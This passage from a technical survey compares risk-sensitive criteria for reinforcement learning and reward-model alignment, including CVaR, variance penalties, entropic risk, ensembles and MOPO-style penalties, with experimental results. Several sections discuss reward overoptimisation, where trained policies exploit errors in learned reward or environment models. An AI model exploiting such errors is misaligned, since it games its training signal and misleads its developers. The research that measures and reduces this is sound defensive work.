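Suppose an episode starts with a coin toss. After tails, the agent receives 20. After heads, it chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. The agent maximises CVaR at α = 0.5. Before the toss, the worst half of outcomes is the outcomes after heads. These average 5 if the agent plans to gamble and 4 if it plans to take the sure reward, so it plans to gamble. But once the coin has landed heads, the worst half of the gamble is 0, so the agent prefers the sure 4.

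This reversal is an example of time inconsistency. It complicates dynamic programming, the standard method for such problems, which works backwards from the last step and replaces each later situation with a single value. That replacement is valid only if the best choice after heads is the same whether the agent judges it before or after the toss. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2021) describes time consistency as crucial to dynamic programming for this reason.

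Dynamic risk restores consistency by applying the criterion at every step. In the example, the agent values heads at 4, then takes the CVaR of 4 and 20, which is also 4. Rigter and colleagues use dynamic risk in their offline method 1R2R. They point out that optimising it amounts to maximising expected reward while an adversary shifts the odds at each step.

A drawback of dynamic CVaR is that its caution compounds with each step. For ten fair bets that each win or lose one point, static CVaR at α = 0.5 gives the total a score of −2.46. Dynamic CVaR at the same level gives −10, the result of losing every bet, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. An α that seems moderate for one step can therefore be extreme over a long episode.

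Scoring every step separately also misrepresents reward uncertainty, because the right reward function is unknown but doesn't change from one step to the next. Suppose an agent answers two prompts and can choose a, b or c for each. Choosing a and then b earns a total of 4 under both functions, while choosing c twice earns 3. If the agent adds up the worst case for each step, a followed by b scores 0, as if Function 2 were right for the first prompt and Function 1 for the second.

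An agent can lose the benefit of a hedge by forgetting what it has already done. After choosing a, it has 4 points under Function 1 and none under Function 2. If it then considers only the second prompt, it picks c and ends with 5.5 points under Function 1 or 1.5 under Function 2. Remembering both running totals would lead it to pick b, which guarantees 4 points under either function. The coin toss between a and b has the same weakness, because an agent that scores its options again after the toss will switch to c.

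Many offline reinforcement learning algorithms subtract a penalty from the value of every uncertain action. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) instead apply pessimism once. Among the value functions that are consistent with the data from one step to the next, they use the one that gives the policy the lowest value at the initial state. When values are linear in d features and there are few actions, their bound on the amount of data needed is lower than an earlier bound by a factor of order d.

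### Which criteria are easy to plan with

The variance penalty is especially awkward over several steps. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an example in which the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and can then take or refuse one more point. If it always takes the point, it ends with 1 or 2. If it refuses the point only after receiving 1, it always ends with 1, with zero variance. Under a variance penalty, the second policy scores higher whenever λ exceeds 2. This is another failure of monotonicity, in which the agent deliberately gives up reward.

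Mannor and Tsitsiklis also prove that the planning problem is NP-hard. They turn a known hard problem, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, into a planning task. Half of all episodes end at once with a total of 0. In the rest, the agent goes through the list and adds or subtracts each number. The variance is zero only if the total in these episodes is also 0, which requires an equal split, so deciding whether a zero-variance policy exists is at least as hard as the original problem. They also provide algorithms that work when the rewards are small whole numbers. Fourteen years later, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the planning problem as lacking an efficient method before offering its own.

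This hardness result concerns the variance of outcomes under a known reward, and it does not carry over to uncertainty about the reward function. A policy's expected return is linear in its occupancies, so its variance across reward functions is

uᵀ Σ u,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards. Maximising the mean minus a multiple of this variance is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves efficiently. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) reaches a similar result for rewards whose distribution is only partly known. With suitable information about their means and covariances, it reduces the search for a policy to another standard type of convex programme.

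Entropic risk is the easiest cautious criterion to use with random outcomes. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the score of two steps satisfies

S(r₁ + r₂) = S(r₁ + S(r₂ given what happened at the first step)).

The agent can therefore replace everything after a given point with its entropic score, just as ordinary dynamic programming replaces it with its mean. Whichever option scores higher after heads also scores higher before the toss, and the agent doesn't need to remember how much reward it has collected. With discounting, where each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, the temperature at step t must be τ/γᵗ. At γ = 0.95 the temperature doubles about every 14 steps, so the agent is less cautious about the distant future.

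CVaR is harder to split into steps. One exact method adds the reward collected so far to the description of each state, which makes the problem much larger. A popular alternative tracks a changing α. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that this alternative can miss the best policy however finely the range of α is divided, which contradicts several published claims. The method works for evaluating a fixed policy, but when it searches for a policy, it lets the agent choose a different action for each α the adversary might assign to a state. An actual policy must be set before the adversary assigns α. The paper finds the same flaw for EVaR but proves that a version of the method is correct for quantiles.

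The difficulty of each criterion thus depends on the source of the uncertainty.

| Criterion | Unknown reward function, known environment | Random outcomes, known reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | Quadratic programme | NP-hard |
| CVaR | Linear programme | Must track past reward |
| Entropic risk | Convex programme | Ordinary dynamic programming, slightly modified |
| Lower quantile | NP-hard | Dynamic programming that tracks α |

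Ease of planning is therefore a good reason to use entropic risk when outcomes are random, but a weak one when only the reward function is uncertain, because CVaR and the variance penalty are then tractable too.

### Why CVaR gradients waste samples

For large problems, engineers usually train a policy by sampling complete runs and adjusting it towards those that went well. To maximise the CVaR of outcomes, the standard method uses only the worst α fraction of runs, so with 20 runs and α = 0.1, it discards 18.

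*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes two further problems. The discarded runs include all the successful ones, so the agent may discover a good strategy and learn nothing from it. Learning can also stop altogether, because each of the worst runs is weighted by its return minus the α quantile, and these weights are all zero if the runs have the same return. This happens easily early in training, when many runs fail in the same way.

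Their remedy uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α. They add a gradient for those quantiles to the usual CVaR gradient, which leaves the goal unchanged. Because quantiles suit dynamic programming, a network can learn to predict them from every step of every run. Each run starts with a quantile level drawn at random between 0 and α, and the algorithm updates that level as rewards arrive. After an unlucky reward, the remaining steps must earn more to reach the same total, so the level rises. The level affects only how training grades each action, and the policy still chooses actions from the current state alone.

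Luo and Delage tested the new method on three tasks, with 20 runs per update and 10 random seeds. In a maze, a short route crossed a cell with a very noisy reward, and a longer, safer route avoided it. The new method quickly settled on the safer route for every seed. A rival method that caps high returns earned good rewards but did not settle on that route for every seed, and the standard CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. In a moon-landing game with noisy rewards on the right-hand side, only the new method learned to land on the left almost every time. Luo and Delage had modified the tasks to make the cautious behaviour easy to recognise, and they leave open whether the quantile updates converge from any starting point.

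CVaR wastes less data when it is applied to reward functions instead of outcomes. PG-BROIL discards no runs, because every run helps to estimate the policy's return under every reward function. At w = 0, however, it ignores the reward functions under which the policy is doing well, and this set can change abruptly from one update to the next. Javed and colleagues suspect that this switching caused the instability they saw near w = 0. They also tried entropic risk, which changes the weights on the reward functions smoothly, and obtained similar results.

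## Evidence from reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most of the experiments below follow Gao and colleagues in using a larger "gold" reward model as the true reward. A cautious score works if policies trained with it, using smaller and less reliable reward models, earn high gold scores. This method can detect overoptimisation but not flaws that the gold model shares with the models under test.

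### The first ensemble experiments

In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared the plain mean, the worst-case score and the variance penalty as ways of combining five reward models. This was an early test of whether coherence matters in practice, because the worst-case score is coherent and the variance penalty is not.

The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the reward models between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments the researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

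The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4. Optimising any of the three ensemble scores gave better final results than the average for a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimising the plain mean eventually led to overoptimisation, but optimising the worst-case score or the variance-penalised score did not.

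The researchers also trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 and lost much of its performance.

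With noisy labels, the variance across the reward models rose about 2.5-fold when PPO trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Training on the mean therefore moves the policy towards responses on which the models disagree, and even a small penalty largely prevents this.

To help separate the benefit of caution from that of averaging five models, the table gives win rates for policies optimised on two ensemble scores against policies optimised on a single reward model, as judged by the gold model. The labels were noisy and λ was 0.5.

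| Reward model size | Optimisation | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, averaging accounts for most of the gain. In PPO, the penalty adds seven or eight percentage points to what averaging achieves.

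The worst-case score did about as well as the variance penalty. It won 58.3% of comparisons in best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter models, and 57.9% in PPO with the smallest ones. If the models' ratings of a response are roughly normally distributed, both scores deduct more when the ratings vary more, so they rank most responses alike. They differ on responses like B, which one model rates far above the others, but the experiments did not measure how often such responses arose. If the variance penalty wrongly rejects one in best-of-n sampling, little is lost, because the 12,500 candidates will usually include another almost as good.

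The results were not very sensitive to λ, and most reasonable values worked well. Ensembles of four or five models performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably predict robustness. In one set of five models, optimising against the model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while optimising against some with lower losses did.

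These models are tiny by current standards, and all the members of an ensemble learned from the same data. In *Helping or Herding?*, released later in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded more cautiously that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it, since their members can share errors. The two papers established that ensembles help, but left open whether the variance is the right thing to penalise.

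### Subtracting the variance or dividing by it

In their paper on risk-aware alignment, Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the probability that a policy trained on a noisy reward is no better than the reference policy under the true reward. Their theory assumes that the learned reward equals the true reward plus a normally distributed error with mean zero. Under that assumption, using the score described earlier, (R − c)/σ², which divides by the variance, minimises the risk of a small update.

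The first tests were simulations in which the true rewards were known. A policy started with equal probabilities on several options and made one small update. The error variances ranged from 0.1 to 5 and were unrelated to how good each option was. The table shows the risk under each score.

| Score | 50 options | 100 options | 500 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward alone | 16.3% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 18.5% |
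| Minus 0.1 × variance | 16.9% | 19.8% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| Minus 1 × variance | 29.1% | 33.0% | 26.3% | 19.7% |
| Divided by variance | 5.5% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 5.8% |

Subtracting a little of the variance made almost no difference, and subtracting more of it usually made matters worse. Some algebra shows why. Measure each option's true reward tᵢ from the average of all the options, so that the tᵢ add up to zero. A small update raises an option's probability in proportion to how far its score is above the average score. If the score is the learned reward Rᵢ, the true gain is proportional to

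Σ tᵢRᵢ.

The learned rewards are right on average, so the expected gain is positive, but errors in them can make the actual gain negative. Subtracting λσᵢ² from each score changes the gain by

−λ Σ tᵢσᵢ².

This amount doesn't depend on the errors, so the penalty doesn't change the noise in the gain. The penalty helps only if the more uncertain options tend to be worse than average, and it does harm if they tend to be better.

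In the simulations, uncertainty was unrelated to quality, so the penalty helped in some problems and hurt in others. These effects don't cancel out, because if the risk starts at 19%, the penalty can lower it by at most 19 percentage points but raise it by up to 81.

We can check this explanation against the table. Banerjee and colleagues scaled the true rewards so that their squares add up to 1. With variances spread as in their simulations, the average variance is about 1.25 and the variance of the variances is about 1.63. For many options, the risk averaged over problems is then approximately

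Φ(−1/√(1.25 + 1.63λ²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This gives 19% for λ = 0, 19% for λ = 0.1 and 28% for λ = 1, close to most of the simulated figures. The results for λ = 1 vary more because each is an average over only ten problems, and the outcome in any one problem depends heavily on whether its good options happen to be the uncertain ones.

Dividing by the variance reduces the noise in the gain by more than it reduces the expected gain, because the policy makes smaller changes to the probabilities of options whose rewards are least reliable. The same kind of calculation gives a predicted risk of 5.7%.

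Dividing by the variance helps only when the variance differs between options and is estimated well enough. In a separate simulation, the learned reward alone had a risk of 3.4%, and dividing by the exact variance reduced this to 0.8%. With variances estimated from five models the risk was 2.3%, but with three models it was 5.2%, which is worse than ignoring uncertainty.

An uneven reference policy also causes trouble, because a KL penalty heavily penalizes changes to the probability of a response that was already unlikely. In the most uneven case tested, updates under a KL penalty had a risk of 41.4% without variance weighting and 37.4% with it. Language models are very uneven reference policies, so the simulations alone can't show whether dividing by the variance would help them.

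### The same comparison with language models

Banerjee and colleagues then used real responses and real reward models. They trained twenty reward models as separate output layers on one billion-parameter language model. They used each model in turn as the learned reward and calculated the variance from the other nineteen. A separate reward model trained on human preferences served as the true reward.

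In one experiment, a small language model wrote sixteen responses to each of 512 prompts, and the researchers computed the best small update exactly. When all sixteen responses started with equal probability, the risk was 29.2% with the learned reward alone, 31.0% after subtracting 0.1 times the variance, and 23.5% after dividing by the variance. When the most likely response started out twenty times as probable as the least likely, the risks were 31.8%, 30.8% and 27.3%, respectively.

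In the main experiment, the researchers trained two language models with PPO. The theoretically best update cannot be computed for long texts, because the probability of any particular text is too small for a computer to represent. The researchers therefore gave PPO the divided score and kept its usual KL penalty. They evaluated each run at its last checkpoint within a given KL limit, and counted the run as a failure if its average gold score on 128 new prompts was no higher than before training.

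| Policy | Score | KL up to 0.5 | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Learned reward alone | 15.5% | 16.2% | 20.2% | 26.7% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Minus 0.1 × variance | 15.7% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 26.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Divided by variance | 14.8% | 16.3% | 18.7% | 21.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Learned reward alone | 27.7% | 36.3% | 47.2% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
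| Qwen2.5-7B | Minus 0.1 × variance | 26.7% | 33.8% | 46.2% | 53.5% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divided by variance | 7.0% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training failed in almost two thirds of runs at the largest limit. Subtracting the variance hardly changed the failure rate, while dividing by it cut the rate to 4.7%.

The difference on Qwen2.5-7B is too large to be chance, even with the smaller of the paper's two inconsistent sample counts (about 20 in the text, 60 to 69 in a table). The KL limits are ceilings, so the policies being compared may have moved by different amounts. This can't explain the difference, because ordinary training was much riskier at the smallest limit than division was at the largest.

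Other features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. The reward models were weak, agreeing with only 58.6% of held-out human preferences on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that handles noise well has more room to help with rewards this noisy than it would with better reward models. The benefit was also much smaller on Pythia-1.4B.

The PPO experiments tested only one subtractive penalty, λ = 0.1. Banerjee and colleagues describe this as the best setting found by Coste and colleagues, but the best value Coste and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling was 0.5. The penalty had little effect in the PPO experiments, as the simulations suggested, since λ = 0.1 was too small to have any effect there. The results don't show what a heavier penalty would do.

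The researchers repeated the Qwen2.5-7B experiment with smaller ensembles. With five models, division's failure rate rose to between 14.2% and 21.5%, still far below the 48.2% to 74.0% for ordinary training. Poorer variance estimates cannot explain all of the increase, because ordinary training, which doesn't use the variance, also failed more often with fewer models.

Coste and colleagues found that a variance penalty helped, but they subtracted it from the mean of five models and compared the result with a single model, so their method also gained from averaging. Banerjee and colleagues isolated the penalty by subtracting it from one model's reward. Averaging can't fully explain Coste and colleagues' result, though, because in PPO the penalty also beat the plain mean of the same five models. They used a larger λ there and optimised much harder, up to a KL divergence of about 150 by their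 estimate. A policy optimised that far is more likely to produce responses that the models overrate.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, provides weaker evidence for division. For each combination of language model and reward model, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a KL penalty multiplied by the variance. The variance-aware policies had more consistent true rewards. But whenever the variance is above 1, that method penalizes every change more heavily, so the policies may have been more consistent only because they stayed closer to where they started. Measuring the risk of performing worse than the reference policy avoids this problem, because a small step in the wrong direction still counts as a failure.

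### When subtraction would be right

The theory behind division assumes that errors average zero for every response. A defender of the variance penalty would reject this assumption, because they see disagreement as a sign that a response is overrated.

If the learned reward exceeds the true reward by kσ² on average, so that more disputed responses are more overrated, subtracting kσ² removes the bias exactly. The corrected reward satisfies Banerjee and colleagues' assumption, so by their theorem the agent should then divide it by the variance. An agent whose learned reward is both biased and noisy has reason to do both, because subtraction corrects the bias and division limits the damage from noise.

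Whether k is positive depends on the responses. In the experiment with sixteen candidates and equal starting probabilities, subtracting the variance slightly raised the risk, which suggests that disagreement between the reward models was not a useful sign of overrating there. Those responses came from a policy that had not yet been optimised against the reward models. Optimisation selects for overrated responses, so k could be larger after training. Fitting k to human comparisons of the trained policy's responses, as described earlier, would test this.

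The theory also assumes normal errors, which means that the mean and variance determine the chance of failure, so it cannot distinguish B from C. Real errors may instead come in clumps. The measure of risk has a similar gap, since it counts how often a policy falls below the reference but not how far. A method that fails rarely but badly would look better than one that fails more often by a trivial amount. Critics make the same complaint about quantiles.

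Division also violates monotonicity, though less severely than subtraction. If A has a minimum variance of 1, as before, B scores 0.17. If Model 5's rating of B then rises from 7 to 12, B's mean rises to 4 but its variance rises to 16, and the score drops to 0.11. The variance-penalized score at λ = 0.5 would drop to −4. As the rating rises further, the divided score approaches zero without becoming negative.

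### CVaR when comparisons are scarce

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses CVaR with rewards learned from a fixed set of human preferences to address epistemic uncertainty. People may compare some behaviours many times and others only once or twice, but a standard Bradley–Terry reward model does not indicate that the rewards for the rarely compared behaviours are less reliable.

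Their method uses comparisons to form a probability distribution over the chance that each recorded run would beat an average one. In the simplest version, the distribution's two parameters start at one, and each win adds one to the first while each loss adds one to the second. A run that won 3 of 4 comparisons then has an estimated chance of 67% with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, while a run that won 30 of 40 has an estimated chance of 74% with a standard deviation of 7 points. A neural network extends these estimates to runs that are similar but not identical, and a second network turns the results into a normal distribution for the reward of each step. The agent then maximises the CVaR of its total reward at α = 0.1.

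The most useful test keeps the reward model fixed and changes only the criterion. Two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a "swimmer", had to reach a target on the other side of a hazardous region, where random disturbances affected their movements. The table compares policies trained on CVaR with policies trained on the mean.

| Robot | Criterion | Average return | Average of worst 10% | Steps in hazardous region |
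|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Mean | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
| Ant | CVaR | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |
| Swimmer | Mean | −2,575 | −4,070 | 231 |
| Swimmer | CVaR | −2,913 | −3,498 | 114 |

CVaR improved the worst outcomes and lowered the average, as intended. But too much caution was counterproductive for the ant, where lowering α to 0.05 reduced both the average return and the average of the worst 10%.

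The results depended on the model of uncertainty as well as the criterion. When Xu and colleagues removed the information about how often runs had been compared but kept CVaR, the ant's worst 10% averaged −2,577, little better than with the mean. They also compared the full method with a cautious policy trained on an ensemble of reward functions. In three mazes, the full method had better worst outcomes and spent less time in the hazardous region, but results varied so much between training runs that the differences in reward are uncertain.

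These experiments can't isolate the effect of reward uncertainty, because the hazardous regions also had random disturbances. The disturbances made the recorded runs through those regions more varied, which left fewer comparisons for each run. An agent that avoids such a region is avoiding both an uncertain reward and an unpredictable environment. The method also treats errors in the reward as independent at each step. Independent errors largely cancel over a long run, but a wrong reward function would be wrong in the same way throughout.

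Xu and colleagues obtained similar results on four tasks with preferences from real people. Their method had the best average over the worst 10% of runs on all four, and the best overall average on three. The environment was again partly random, because the researchers had added occasional large penalties for moving too fast or leaning too far.

Language models are a cleaner setting because their environment is not random. Xu and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 safety comparisons, then asked GPT-4o to compare the trained and original models' answers to 280 potentially harmful prompts.

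| Method | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 53.2% | 59.3% |
| Distributional preference learning | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| CVaR with comparison counts | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Distributional preference learning, the second method in the table, also trains a cautious policy on a distribution of rewards. Its distribution represents differences between the people or goals behind the preferences rather than a shortage of data. With 280 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the results give some support to both cautious methods over ordinary RLHF but don't show which of the two is better.

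None of these comparisons included a variance penalty. They support using CVaR instead of the mean when data are scarce, but they don't show that CVaR is better than subtracting the variance or dividing by it.

### Exponential utility and disagreement among raters

Quantile reward models represent a different kind of uncertainty, which *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) explicitly identifies as aleatoric. Here that means disagreement among raters. If some people find a response excellent and others find it offensive, an ordinary reward model may predict a reward in between, while a quantile model predicts the whole range.

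Dorka's model predicts nineteen quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of nineteen attributes such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A small network weights the attributes according to the prompt. Each quantile of the total score is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at the same level, such as 5%. This would be exactly right if all the attributes rose and fell together. If a rater who dislikes a response for one reason tends to like it for another, the model overstates the range of the total score.

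To train a cautious policy, Dorka averages the utility −exp(−r/τ) over the predicted quantiles, using a parameter that corresponds to 1/τ. This ranks individual responses in the same order as entropic risk, which is an increasing function of the same average. But the two can rank policies differently. Suppose τ = 1 and the rewards are certain. A policy that earns 1 on one prompt and −1 on another has an average entropic score of 0, the same as a policy that earns 0 on both. Its average utility is −1.54, however, compared with −1 for the second policy. Training on the utility therefore penalizes variation in reward between prompts as well as disagreement between raters.

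Dorka trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter language model, one on this utility and the other on the expected reward. The cautious version ended with higher 5% to 25% quantiles and about the same expected reward. However, these scores came from the same reward model used in training, so any error in it that a policy had learned to exploit would also have raised that policy's scores in the evaluation.

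The experiment therefore shows that exponential utility can shift a policy away from responses that the model predicts some people will dislike, with little loss on average. It doesn't show that the method protects against a wrong reward model. A separate result supports the model's predictions. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rate the better of two responses higher, the quantile model scored 91.2, slightly above the 90.8 of a similar model that predicts single values.

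### Caution about outputs under a given reward

Other work, including the risk-averse fine-tuning with CVaR described earlier, applies risk measures to the spread of a policy's outputs while taking the reward or cost model as given.

Chittepu and colleagues go further by comparing whole distributions of harm scores. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), scores the helpfulness and harm of each response with separate models. The earlier Safe RLHF method limits only the average harm score. RAD aims for stochastic dominance, which means the trained policy is no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given harm score.

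Exact dominance is hard to optimise, so RAD uses a substitute. It sorts both policies' costs from lowest to highest, compares them position by position, and requires the reductions to add up to at least a chosen minimum. This substitute is weaker than dominance because it ignores positions where costs increase. Suppose five equally likely responses from the reference policy have costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the trained policy's have costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The reductions average 2, which could satisfy the requirement even though the worst cost has doubled. Giving more weight to the highest costs makes such a result less likely, since improvements elsewhere then count for less.

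In experiments, RAD made responses less harmful than Safe RLHF did, including on a benchmark unlike the training data, and remained competitive in helpfulness. This is evidence that considering the whole range of costs can improve safety when the cost model is reasonably accurate. The experiments provide little guidance on what to do when the cost model may be wrong. If the model assigns a low cost to a harmful response, a policy that produces that response more often will appear safer.

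Adapting such a method to reward uncertainty would require several cost models. An engineer could compute the policy's average cost under each one and apply the risk measure to those averages, as Brown and colleagues did with rewards inferred from demonstrations. A harmful response to which only one model assigns a high cost would then count against the policy, by an amount that depends on the weight the risk measure gives that model.

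## Evidence from offline reinforcement learning

Most offline benchmarks test uncertainty about how the environment behaves, not about which reward is right. They are still relevant to the choice of criterion, because a policy can exploit errors in a learned model of the environment just as it exploits errors in a learned reward. One advantage over experiments with a gold reward model is that researchers can run the finished policy in the original simulator and measure its true return.

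The most widely used benchmark, D4RL, contains recorded runs of simulated robots called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. The "random" datasets come from an untrained policy and the "medium" ones from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" datasets contain the runs collected while training a policy until it reached a set standard, and "medium-expert" datasets mix medium runs with expert ones. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

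### The bound behind MOPO

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted the uncertainty penalty to this setting. Their method fits an ensemble of models that predict the next state and reward, then simulates short runs that start from recorded states. It trains the policy on real and simulated steps, replacing each simulated reward with

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for action a in state s.

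The argument for this penalty starts from an exact identity. Let G(s, a) be the average true value of the next state under the learned model, minus its average true value under the real dynamics. The model's overestimate of a policy's return is γ times the discounted sum of G along the simulated run, where γ is the discount factor. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, no value exceeds r_max/(1 − γ), so G is at most that amount times the distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state.

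Now suppose that u is never smaller than this distance, and set λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ). The penalised return can't exceed the true return, so an agent that maximises it is maximising a guaranteed lower bound. Yu and colleagues also show how much the agent can lose. If ε(π) is the discounted total of u along the simulated runs of a policy π, the trained policy's true return is at least

true return of π − 2λ · ε(π), for every policy π.

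One λε(π) is the penalty on π, and the other allows for the model underestimating π's return. Since u is usually small for the policy that collected the data, the trained policy should do about as well as that policy.

The bound supports a penalty proportional to the error, as a standard deviation is, and gives no reason to square the error. It also extends to unknown rewards, because the reward can be treated as part of the next state. But the bound requires the error estimate u to be at least as large as the true error everywhere, and an ensemble can't guarantee that if its members share a flaw.

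In practice, each model predicts an average outcome and a spread around it, and Yu and colleagues set u to the largest spread that any model predicts. They acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee, and they treat λ as a parameter to tune. The original penalty measures the noise that the models predict, although the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as disagreement within the ensemble. If one model predicts a higher average reward, the original penalty doesn't change, so the problem with response B does not arise.

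On D4RL, the method beat the same training procedure without a penalty on 11 of 12 datasets, with an average score of 36.7 against 23.5. The exception was Hopper medium-expert, where the penalised policy scored 23.7 and the unpenalised one 56.0.

The penalty also allowed new behaviour. Yu and colleagues took recordings of HalfCheetah running and changed the reward to favour jumping. The penalised policy scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded episode.

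### Which measure of uncertainty to penalise

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well six penalties track the real error of a learned model. They first applied each model to datasets collected by other policies. They then trained policies without a penalty, kept those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their simulated steps in the real simulator. The second test is more relevant because those policies had exploited the model's errors.

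The table gives rank correlations between each penalty and the squared prediction error. A value of 1 means the penalty ranks the errors perfectly.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | Hopper, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
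| Largest gap between two models | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The near-tie between the standard deviation and the variance is unsurprising, because squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order. Neither is clearly better on ordinary correlations, which do depend on the size of the penalty. The variance had slightly higher correlations on other datasets (0.67 to 0.64 for HalfCheetah and 0.59 to 0.56 for Hopper), while the standard deviation had a higher correlation on HalfCheetah's exploiting policies (0.52 to 0.49).

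Every useful penalty tracked errors less well on HalfCheetah once policies had exploited the model. An ensemble that seems well calibrated on recorded data may therefore be less well calibrated on the states and actions a policy reaches.

Tuning mattered far more than the choice between the standard deviation and the variance. Lu and colleagues used an automated search to choose the penalty, its weight λ, the length of the simulated runs and the number of models for each dataset. The average score rose from 34.2, for their own implementation of MOPO, to 65.2. The best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39 and the best run length from 5 to 47 steps, whereas Yu and colleagues had tried only the values 1 and 5 for each.

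On Hopper medium-expert, the best settings found in the search still used MOPO's own penalty, but with λ = 39, runs of 43 steps and 12 models. The score rose from 24.9 to 105.8. The penalty had seemed harmful on this dataset because it needed different settings.

The search selected the standard deviation for six datasets, the variance for three and MOPO's penalty for three. The variance never scored well on Hopper but brought significant gains on HalfCheetah, so neither it nor the standard deviation is better in general. The search also ranked settings by their results in the real simulator, which an offline agent has no access to. A single configuration for all datasets gives a fairer estimate of what an engineer could achieve. With the standard deviation as the penalty, 20-step runs and an automatically adjusted weight, it averaged 49.0, a gain of 43% over MOPO.

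None of these penalties depends on whether the uncertain outcomes are good or bad. If four models predict that a robot will keep walking and the fifth predicts a different position, the penalty is the same whether that position means a fall or a faster stride. A criterion that distinguishes the two must use the value of each predicted state.

### Reweighting transitions toward bad outcomes

Rigter and colleagues' method 1R2R uses those values. It replaces the penalty with a coherent risk measure, which it applies as follows:

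1. Train an ensemble of models on the dataset. Each predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Start a simulated run from a recorded state and let the current policy choose an action.
3. Draw several possible next states from the ensemble and estimate the value of each.
4. Change their probabilities to the worst ones that the risk measure allows. For CVaR at α = 0.5 with ten candidates, the five with the lowest values get a probability of 0.2 each and the others get zero.
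5. Draw the next state from these new probabilities, add the step to the simulated data, and continue the run.
6. Update the policy and the value estimates on a mixture of real and simulated steps, then repeat from step 2.

An action can have widely varying outcomes because the models disagree or because each model predicts a lot of noise, and the reweighting lowers its value in both cases. If both kinds of uncertainty are normal, with standard deviations σ_E (epistemic) and σ_A (aleatoric), and value changes by K per unit of state, then CVaR at α = 0.1 deducts

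1.755 · |K| · √(σ_E² + σ_A²).

With K = 1, σ_E = 3 and σ_A = 4, the deduction is 8.8. Collecting enough data to remove all the epistemic uncertainty would reduce it only to 7.0. In a noisy environment, such a rule responds weakly to epistemic uncertainty.

1R2R has only one setting for its caution towards both kinds of uncertainty, random fluctuations and model error. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) points out that random fluctuations average out when a policy runs many times, but a model error affects every run. Rigter and colleagues suggest measures that set the caution towards each source separately.

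### Deterministic tasks

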